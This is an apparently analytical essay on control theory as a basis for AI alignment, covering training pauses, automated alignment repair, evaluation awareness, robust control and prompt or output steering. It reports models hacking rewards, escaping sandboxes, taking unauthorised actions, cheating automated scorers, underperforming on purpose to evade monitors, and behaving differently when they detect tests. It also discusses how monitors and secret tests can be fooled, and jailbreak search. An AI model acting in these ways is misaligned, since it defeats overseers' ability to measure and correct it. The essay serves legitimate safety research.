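With a three-round delay, corrections arrive so late that they keep pushing the system after it has passed the target. The developers could use gentler corrections. Any correction between 0.2 and about 0.37 times the measured error is stable, but at 0.3 the misalignment shrinks by only about 4% a round. If the misalignment grew by more than a third each round without correction, no fixed multiple of a three-round-old measurement would stabilise it. A controller could instead estimate the present error from the old measurement and the corrections made since, but this would require a fairly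 accurate estimate of the growth rate, which the simple controller did not need.

The other remedy is to slow down. If a measurement takes six weeks and a round of improvement takes two, the result is three rounds old when it arrives. If each round takes three weeks instead, the result is only two rounds old, and the original correction becomes stable again without a better sensor or actuator. If improvement stops until the result arrives, the delay is zero rounds. This seems to me the best argument for Millidge's pauses.

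Pausing does nothing for a sensor that is wrong. If the sensor always reads too high by an amount b, then

x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) − 0.5b,

and the system settles at x = −1.67b. The controller has produced a lasting misalignment larger than the sensor's error. Adding the integral term of a PID controller, which responds to accumulated error, would bring the reading to exactly zero. The true misalignment would then be b in size, and nobody watching the sensor would see anything amiss. A sensor that registers only part of the problem can be worse still: if it picks up less than 40% of the misalignment, the corrections are too weak and the misalignment grows without limit.

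### Pausing to correct, in 2026

Companies have since begun to interrupt training to correct it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest example. In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, the company noticed *reward hacking*, or earning a high score without doing the task properly. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model, changed the training tasks and resumed.

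This is very nearly Millidge's loop. The sensor picked up a visible symptom, the delay lasted days, and the actuator was restoring a saved copy, which a rocket cannot do. But by spring the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its training environments (the tasks together with the software that scores them) for about a month. It flagged over 10% of those in use for faults including reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after repair. A loop can fail even when its sensor is right, as happened when human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms and left some faulty environments in use.

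Anthropic also has evidence that training can make a model more misaligned, as the toy equation assumes. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved less before this training. The experiment does not give a growth rate, and nobody knows whether such misalignment would compound from one generation of models to the next.

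The better-known pauses came in the summer, after models at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

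So both companies used the time largely to build systems for monitoring and containing their models. OpenAI's new system runs a detector on the model's activations at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the whole process uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic's new classifier is faster and can block an action before it runs.

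A response within minutes or an hour is quick enough to interrupt an attack, but changing a model's dispositions is a separate feedback loop with much longer delays. When Anthropic later examined its own incidents, it found a fourth that its first search had missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. By then it had tested at least two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which had caused incidents of their own, so the feedback came at least two model generations late.

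The sensors had other weaknesses. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads this reasoning on the incident, the monitor treated the claim as true and raised no alarm, though other monitors would have caught the incident.

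The evidence about actuators is more encouraging. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for this biased reasoning, but adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced the bias on a held-out test. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These results support Millidge's claim that one can correct a system without fully understanding it, although 30% is still too high. Because the test was a simulation, and the newer models wrote that it was one before doing harm, the figures may also be a poor guide to how they would behave on real systems.

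OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

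Each of these pauses responded to a particular problem, whereas Millidge proposes pausing as a regular step. Anthropic's chief executive outlined a plan closer to that proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. In the essay, Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days and says the company may lengthen its own wait over time.

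Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level of capability that worries him, so the waits would add 84 days in total (own calculation). 14 days also looks short from the standpoint of control, which requires a wait at least as long as it takes to measure and correct a model. Anthropic's overhaul of its training environments took about a month, and its agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, which would just fit into the 60 days that Amodei recommends.

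The 14-day wait is also a fixed period that doesn't depend on a test result, so it allows time for feedback but isn't itself feedback. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. This second measure is a rough form of feedback, because it depends on a vague result, the company's own satisfaction.

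### Automating the correction

If self-improvement speeds up, people may be too slow to make the corrections. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fixes safety failures through further training, with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) later tested the idea on ten failures, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with prompts designed to defeat safety training.

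For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model. An agent proposed a training method, waited for a monitor to approve the code, and then trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for all five to see. In control theory terms, the benchmarks were the sensors and the short training runs were the actuators. With roughly 150 scored attempts for each failure, each agent got a result every hour or two (own calculation).

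The scoring was designed to limit the harm from a single faulty benchmark, the equivalent of a faulty sensor in a control system. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and makes no progress on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero (own calculation). When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

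According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers. But the researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents could revise theirs dozens of times. The comparison is therefore at least as much a test of feedback as of people against machines.

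One experiment bears directly on Millidge's hope that a weaker system can correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. It had to address all ten failures together, since fixing one can worsen another. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released version. This is encouraging, but the difference in capability was small (156 versus 158 on a general index), and the early version had already had some alignment training. The final score also came from the same automated audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the results, so an error in the audit would have affected both the correction and its evaluation.

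The agents sometimes exploited their sensors. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

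Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title is more accurate. The agents could work only on failures that already had a test. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could cause the sort of drift that Millidge's loop is supposed to correct. Each new method started from the same original model, so the agents were looking for one good correction to a system that did not change. To test continual correction, researchers would have to train the repaired model on other tasks, measure its drift, repair it again, and repeat this for many rounds.

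## The case against control theory as the foundation

Few people object to correcting AI systems as they change. Critics doubt that the mathematics of correction can be the basis for the rest of alignment, and some propose a foundation they think is better.

### Missing equations

Millidge's rocket has thrusters, and its engineers can use Newton's laws to calculate where a burn of a given length will take it. Nobody has equations for what happens to a model's values when it helps build its successor. Critics of the rocket argument say that finding those equations is the hard part, and that control theory contributes only a framework.

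A sharper version of this complaint is that control theory assumes developers can reliably measure how far a network is from its target, which they can't yet do. Engineers need the theory because they can't simply put an aircraft where they want it. They can move only a few surfaces, and the aircraft takes time to respond. AI developers can change every weight in a network, so if they could also measure the distance to the target, they could keep adjusting the weights to reduce it, as ordinary training does, and would hardly need control theory.

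The first complaint is largely true. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe the theoretical understanding of language models as "disproportionately nascent". They blame the models' size, and behaviours that appear only in large models and don't fit a single theory. But their survey also contains equations that a control engineer would recognise. According to the *data mixing laws*, a model's prediction error L on one kind of text is

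L = c + k · exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the shares of the training text that come from each source, and developers fit the other numbers to small training runs. Suppose c = 2, k = 1 and only the share of code matters, with t = −1. Raising that share from 10% to 30% then lowers the error from 2.90 to 2.74 (own calculation with invented numbers). Developers can use the fitted law to predict how a large model will do on a mixture that nobody has tried. Control engineers call this *system identification*: working out a plant's equations from its responses. Researchers therefore know some of the dynamics, though this law predicts how well a model predicts text, not how honest it is.

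The drift example showed that feedback can work without exact equations, and that a late measurement can make a good correction harmful. The warning about late measurement is a real but modest insight. The dynamics also matter even with access to every weight, since repairing one failure can worsen another. But the stronger objection still holds, because every successful loop in that example had a sensor that actually measured misalignment.

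### Size and sudden change

The equation that produced the gain of 0.618 had one unknown. With n state variables, it has about n²/2 unknowns. Treating each weight as a state variable, a network with a billion weights, which is small by present standards, would have 5 × 10¹⁷ unknowns. Storing them at four bytes each would take two million terabytes (own calculation). Perrier acknowledges this difficulty, as well as the view of some complexity scientists that the most important behaviour comes from interactions that a reductionist analysis will miss.

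Besides pointing to stochastic control, he replies that a rough or hierarchical model may still give a useful safety bound. Engineers already steer robot swarms, whose group behaviour is emergent. Model predictive control gives up perfect optimality so that a computer can find an answer in time.

The reply is right that size alone settles nothing. A house contains far more molecules than any network has weights, and a thermostat manages with one number because temperature summarises the molecules well enough for heating. Whether a language model has summaries of this kind is an open question. Gan and colleagues describe one encouraging theorem, by Zakerinia and colleagues, about networks that learn many related tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new examples exceeds the error on the training examples by at most

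√[ (ℓ · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ],

where N is the total number of examples and ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe all the trained models together. The number of weights does not appear. If 10,000 bits are enough and there are a million examples, the gap is at most 0.06 with 95% confidence, however large the network is (own calculation). But this is a bound on average error for examples like the training ones, so it offers little protection against an attacker. It also doesn't identify any quantities for a controller to measure.

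Perrier's appeal to stochastic methods is weaker. Adding randomness to the model of a plant doesn't make the plant smaller, and a problem is usually harder to solve when its state is hidden.

Sudden change is more troublesome than size. After correction, the misalignment in the drift example followed x(t+1) = 0.7x(t). Suppose that large misalignments also feed on themselves:

x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + x(t)³.

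Near zero the new term is negligible, so a developer would still see the misalignment shrink by about 30% a round. A misalignment of 0.5 becomes 0.475 and keeps shrinking toward zero, but one of 0.6 becomes 0.636 and then grows without limit (own calculation). Control theorists can find the dividing line with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that proves a region safe by falling at every step inside it. Here x² falls whenever x is between −0.548 and 0.548. But they need to know the equation to do this, and a training run that gives a model a new ability may change the equation as well as the state. Perrier's reply therefore works much better for gradual change than for abrupt change.

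### A system that only looks aligned

The drift example also assumes that the controller can detect misalignment. Some alignment researchers fear that the first very capable system will already have goals of its own, and will accept correction only because it is too weak to resist. The measured misalignment would then be close to zero from the start, so the controller would do almost nothing until the system was strong enough to resist correction.

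To behave this way, a system has to recognise when people are testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that training had greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in two OpenAI models. But after the training, the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they misbehaved less when they did. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests.

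Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell test transcripts from real ones. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output or was only scoring it. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

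The scores depend partly on the materials. In a side experiment, the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, and every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as most like real use. More importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models to look for tests, and did not measure whether models do this unprompted or act differently as a result.

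Models do bring up being tested without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic found significantly more of them in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It says that Mythos 5's awareness of tests is significant and does not always appear in the model's words.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this silent awareness in six models with public weights. In each model, they found a pattern in the activations that separated honesty-test questions from ordinary conversations, scoring above 70% on the same measure at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the pattern barely predicted which answers would contain one. The pattern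 may partly reflect how test questions are worded, but reading a model's answers is evidently a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

There is some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal representation of being in a test made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic notes an innocent explanation, which is that the model may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a situation is artificial, in which case it would also do this in real use.

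OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how difficult the measurement problem has become. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as its predecessor. But Astra also has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. The drop in warnings could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misalignment. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked for it, so those results do not show that Astra evades monitoring without being told to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

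Such blind spots can cause a feedback loop to fail. The loop in the drift example failed once its sensor missed more than 60% of the misalignment.

Perrier's answer is game-theoretic control. The designer looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The designer can then change the rewards, the information or the permitted actions until the equilibrium is acceptable.

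Developers can use game theory to calculate what share of tasks must be secret tests to deter misbehaviour. Suppose a model with hidden goals gains 1 by misbehaving on a real task and loses 9 by misbehaving in a test. If a share p of its tasks are secret tests, the model gains on average from misbehaving only when 1 − p is greater than 9p, so the developer needs more than 10% of tasks to be tests. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and never mistakes a real task for one, the developer needs about 36%. If it recognises all of them, no share is enough (own calculations). Because the developer needs more tests when the model recognises more of them, developers have a reason to make tests resemble real work.

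Perrier's answer depends on the model's loss from being detected, which stays at 9 only as long as people can retrain it or shut it down. Once the model can resist, the loss might fall to 0.1, and 91% of its tasks would have to be tests (own calculation). The designer also has to estimate what the model gains from misbehaving, which is difficult when its goals are hidden. The answer is useful against a deceptive system that is still weak, but it doesn't meet the objection, which was about strong systems.

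### Optimal is not robust

Control engineers have their own reason to distrust optimality. An *LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) controller* feeds a Kalman filter's estimate of the state to an optimal regulator. By the late 1970s, engineers knew that the regulator alone, given exact readings of the state, has a guaranteed *stability margin*, meaning that the loop stays stable even if the input acts only half as strongly as the model predicts, or many times more strongly. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed with a counterexample that LQG controllers have no such guarantee.

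His plant has two state variables, whose rates of change are

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w.

Here u is the control input and w is a random disturbance of strength σ. The sensor reads x₁ with some noise, and the cost adds up q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² over time. Doyle then supposes that the input really acts m times as strongly as the designer thinks. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

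With q and σ both equal to 1, the loop becomes unstable if the input is 5.6% too strong. With both equal to 1,000, it becomes unstable if the input is 0.09% too strong. No choice of q and σ lets the loop tolerate an excess of 6.25% (own calculations from Doyle's formula).

The filter is responsible because it predicts the effect of each correction from the designer's model. When a correction acts more strongly than predicted, the filter attributes the difference to the state of the plant, and the controller responds to an error that isn't there. Doyle suggested making the filter less than optimal by designing it for fictitious disturbances. The table shows the effect of designing it for a disturbance that enters along with the control input and is a million times stronger than the real one.

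| Design, with q = σ = 1 | Values of m for which the loop is stable (own calculations) |
|---|---|
| Optimal regulator with exact readings | above 0.47 |
| Optimal regulator with optimal filter | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Same regulator, filter designed for the fictitious disturbance | 0.52 to 6.0 |

In exchange for the wider margin, the filter follows the sensor more closely and passes on more of its noise.

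Perrier's two-layer example is an LQG design. The state is the model's weights, the control input is the training update, and the only measurement is a noisy safety score. He relies on the separation principle to show that the combination of estimator and controller has the lowest expected cost. Doyle's result means that we can't infer from this how the loop behaves when the equations are slightly wrong. Not every LQG loop is fragile, though. With a single model weight, and equal weighting of error, effort and noise, Perrier's loop tolerates an input up to 3.2 times as strong as expected (own calculation).

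His example has a different problem when there is more than one weight. Suppose there are two weights and the score is their sum. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the score doesn't change. Random noise in training pushes the two weights apart, and a controller that measures only the score can't bring them back. After 10,000 updates, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each weight, the difference between them is typically about 141 (own calculation). Developers can fix this toy example by reading the weights directly. Drift is much harder to fix in a disposition that no test score reflects.

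Robust control adds a way to calculate how much modelling error a loop can tolerate. For errors in the strength of the input, the engineer calculates how strongly the controller responds to an oscillation injected at the plant's input. The loop is guaranteed to stay stable if the largest response at any frequency, multiplied by the largest proportional error, is below 1. In Doyle's example, the response is up to 17.9 times the injected signal, so the loop stays stable with errors of up to 5.6%. *H-infinity control*, a standard robust method, chooses the controller to keep this peak response low.

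Allowing for more uncertainty weakens the performance a controller can guarantee. If a designer knows exactly how strongly the input acts in the one-variable plant, one correction can remove the whole error. If the strength could be anywhere from half to twice the expected value, the best fixed gain is 0.8, which guarantees only that the error shrinks by at least 40% a step. If the range is from a tenth to ten times the expected value, the guarantee falls to 2% a step (own calculations).

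Doyle's result suggests that Perrier emphasizes the wrong part of control theory, though it doesn't refute his position, since he also recommends robust control. Nobody has an accurate model of how a language model responds to training, so optimal control is a strange part to make central. Robust control would be a better choice, provided somebody can set its bounds.

### Other foundations

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a rival approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a mathematical model of the world in which an AI acts, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification in that model. This is closer to control theory than Perrier's contrast with deductive logic implies. The world model corresponds to the plant and the specification to the target, and the lack of them limits both approaches. The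 framework also allows guarantees that hold with high probability. Verification has the advantage that it can check a system built by any method, whereas a control engineer has to design the controller. Progress towards such proofs for language models has been limited, and Gan and colleagues list the mathematical limits of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges.

Other researchers would begin with interpretability, since people who understood a network's internal workings could change them directly. Perrier thinks interpretability and control theory are complementary, and he is probably right. The activation pattern that Heidari and colleagues found is in effect a sensor for something mostly missing from the models' words, but a sensor doesn't determine how large a correction should be.

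Empirical iteration has the best record so far. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents repaired ten alignment failures by trying methods and keeping what worked, without any control theory. Perrier doesn't oppose iteration, but wants a principled account of when and how to adapt. Control theory can explain why iteration fails when results arrive late or the sensor is wrong, but nobody has yet shown that it would have led to better repairs. Iteration works only if people survive their mistakes, however, and practitioners who rely on gradual deployment are betting that the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from.

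*Position* (2026), a paper on keeping AI systems under human control, argues that control should not replace alignment. It uses "controllability" to mean people's ability to interrupt or override a system, which differs from the term's meaning in engineering. On this view, alignment makes unsafe behaviour less likely, and controllability is the last line of defence when it happens anyway. The paper concedes that stronger control could create new kinds of failure and lead to disputes about who has the authority to override a system.

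James Mazzu's *Supertrust* proposal goes further and rejects permanent control as a goal. Mazzu argues that if people set out to control a superintelligence forever, it will learn to distrust them and see them as a threat. He recommends building mutual trust instead, with temporary controls like those parents place on children. Perrier doesn't discuss this view. A control theorist could reply that feedback needn't be permanent, since a designer can weaken the corrections as evidence of good behaviour accumulates.

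Whether it is safe to give a system autonomy after a trial period depends on whether the drift has stopped. In the drift example, misalignment starts to grow again as soon as the developers stop correcting it. Mazzu hopes that a system which trusts people will not drift in this way. Checking this would take better measurements than permanent control requires, because people would be giving up the chance to correct later mistakes. A system that behaved well only while it was weak would pass the trial period and receive its autonomy.

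## Can prompts and output filters steer a model reliably?

Much of the case against control theory rests on the difficulty of measuring what happens inside a model. Prompts and outputs are text that anyone can read, so they are a good place to test what control theory can do for a real language model. Here the control input is the prompt, and the state is the text so far, which determines the probability of every possible next token when the weights are fixed.

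### What a prompt can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies a setup in which a controller can add a prompt before a piece of text but cannot change the text itself. The *reachable set* contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens will make the model produce. Suppose the fixed text is "The Titanic sank in the year" and the wanted next token is "green". With k = 10, "green" is reachable if at least one prompt of ten tokens or fewer makes the model produce it next. Falcon, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts (own calculation).

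In this framework, a model is *controllable* if every possible output is reachable from every fixed text. Nobody could check that, so the researchers used a weaker measure, the share of examples in a dataset for which the desired output is reachable with k tokens.

They also proved a limit on what a prompt can do to a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that mixes the tokens' lists of activations. The layer's output for each token is a weighted sum of contributions from all the tokens. Take the output that the fixed text would give for token i without any prompt, and let s be the size of the part that points away from the wanted output. The prompt has to cancel that part, and each prompt token can contribute at most γ towards doing so. The wanted output is therefore out of reach if

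s > kγ, where γ = (e^α / g) · σM.

Here M is the maximum size of a prompt token's list, and σ is the most the layer can stretch it. The fraction e^α/g limits how much attention a prompt token can receive compared with the fixed text. If s is 12 and γ is 1.5, no prompt shorter than eight tokens can work (own calculation with invented numbers).

This is an impossibility result, which testing could never provide. But it applies to one layer, and to lists of activations instead of words. It can only rule outputs out, so an output it doesn't rule out may still be unreachable.

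To study whole models, Bhargava and colleagues had to search for prompts. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are now old and small, on fixed texts from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. Each model always output its most likely next token, and the researchers looked only at the first one.

| Wanted next token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The one that really came next (5,000 examples) | over 97% for all three models |
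| Each of the model's own 75 most likely tokens, for 25 texts | at least 85% for all three models |
| One drawn at random from the whole range, likely to unlikely | 46% for Falcon-7b |

A prompt of four tokens or fewer could make some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely. Among the random tokens for which the search found a prompt, the unlikely ones needed prompts about as long as the likely ones. A low probability is therefore poor evidence that a model will not produce something. The shares of tokens reached are also minimums, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

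### Who gains from a large reachable set

A large reachable set helps a designer only if the designer chooses the prompt. For prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues used a search method that other researchers had invented to write *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a safety-trained model produce objectionable content. A model that was fully controllable in their sense could be prompted to give instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever text it started from. A designer wants to be able to reach a large set of outputs with their own instructions while preventing users from reaching any harmful ones.

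The malicious user also has an easier task than the developer. The definition allows a different prompt for each fixed text and desired output, and a malicious user who needs only one harmful answer can tailor the prompt to get it. A developer usually has to write one set of instructions that works with whatever users type afterwards. Even if a suitable prompt exists for every text, there may be no single prompt that works for all of them.

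Also, a prompt that produces the wanted output once may not do so reliably. If a prompt raises the wanted token's probability to 30% and no other token has more than 20%, a model that always picks the most likely token will produce it every time, but a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities, as most products do, will produce it only 30% of the time. Long answers are less reliable still. If each token of a 100-token answer has a 99% chance of being the right one, the whole answer will be right only 37% of the time (own calculation).

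### Measuring controllability in 2026

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate reachable sets without knowing the model's internals. Their method applies to language models and image generators. They choose a property to control, such as the formality of a text, and a program to measure it. They then divide the possible values into N bins, sample prompts from a chosen distribution, and record which bins the outputs fall into.

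Their first theorem gives the number of samples needed. With at least N samples, and at least

ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p),

the probability is at least 1 − δ that the record includes every bin that the sampled prompts reach with a probability of p or more. With two bins, safe and unsafe, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, that means about 3,700 samples. If all of them are safe, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one such prompt in 1,000 gives an unsafe output. To get the same confidence for one prompt in a million takes about 3.7 million samples (own calculations).

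The theorem makes no assumption about the model's equations, so it avoids the objection that nobody knows them. But it doesn't cover any bin rarer than p. Like red teaming, it also covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, so it offers little protection against jailbreaks. Cheng and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that the theorem could later be used to estimate what adversarial prompts can reach.

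A second theorem covers controllability, which they relax to mean that a value can be reached from most opening texts. In the experiments, "most" means at least 90%. They sample openings, estimate the set of values reachable from each, and keep the values that appear in every set. With a 5% tolerance for each of the theorem's two error terms, this takes 57 openings (own calculation), each with its own set of sampled prompts.

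In the main experiment, three small language models had to write texts with a given formality between 0 and 1. If a text missed the target, the next message included the requested formality, the text's actual formality, and whether the text was too formal or too informal. This setup is a feedback loop, although Nosrati and colleagues classify prompting as open-loop control. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot instead of settling on the requested value, even though the feedback included both the requested and actual values.

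Success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B could cover 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B only 7%. Qwen sometimes fell back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. But when asked for an even or odd number, Qwen was perfect and Gemma was not fully controllable.

The image models are the clearest case of models that can produce a full range of outputs but can't reliably produce the one requested. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, could produce the whole range of colour saturation, so they were controllable by the definition. But the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation delivered was below 0.1.

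SmolLM3-3B had roughly the opposite problem with even and odd numbers. It usually gave the right kind, but it didn't count as controllable because it failed from some openings. Both measures matter for safety, and a good average can hide the openings from which control fails.

Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the controllable range of formality grew steadily with size, but accuracy improved little beyond 4 billion. Without examples, the largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, which may follow such requests much better. The method would apply unchanged to larger models, so it is more useful than these particular results. It gives alignment researchers a common test of whether a control input works, which Perrier says they lack.

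### Barriers in the output

A designer who cannot rely on prompts can check the text as the model writes it. Engineers keep cars from hitting obstacles with a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The controller limits how fast h may fall, so that the car brakes early instead of at the wall. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied this to text. Each new token may reduce h by at most a fraction a of its present value:

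h(next) ≥ (1 − a) · h(now).

If h = 0.4 and a = 0.25, the next value must be at least 0.3, and the one after that at least 0.225. Multiplying a positive number by 0.75 never makes it negative, so a text that starts out safe, as measured by h, stays safe. If a = 1, the rule blocks only tokens that would make h negative, which is an ordinary blocklist. If a = 0, the rule never lets h fall.

Their test used Llama 3 8B, and the goal was to write only positive text. A separate classifier gave each text positive, neutral and negative scores, and h was the positive score minus the larger of the other two. For example, h is 0.4 when the scores are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. If a token changed the scores to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, h would fall to 0.25. The filter would block that token under the rule above, even though the text would still count as positive.

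The filter tries the possible next tokens in order, starting with the most likely. It computes h for the text with each token added and stops when it has found 30 tokens that satisfy the rule. It then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, of all the ways to obey the rule, rescaling changes the model's probabilities least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

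A 2024 experiment generated 100 texts from the opening "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for a barrier with a = 0.8 and 162 for one with a = 0.3. The barriers apparently rejected fewer tokens because they slowed the text's approach to the boundary, which kept it out of places where most continuations were forbidden.

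A broader test did not confirm this. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) used 50 openings from Reddit that the unfiltered model had continued in a way that was not positive. Another language model judged how natural and positive the results were.

| Largest fall in h allowed per token | Tokens blocked per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
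|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 100% (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| 80% | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 60% | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 40% | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 20% | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 0% | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

All the filters made the text more positive, and most added only about 20% to the time per token. But the barriers that allowed falls of 20% to 80% were not clearly better than the blocklist on any of these measures. Only the strictest filter stood out, and one of its texts ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely" and "#fun", which kept raising h without making sense.

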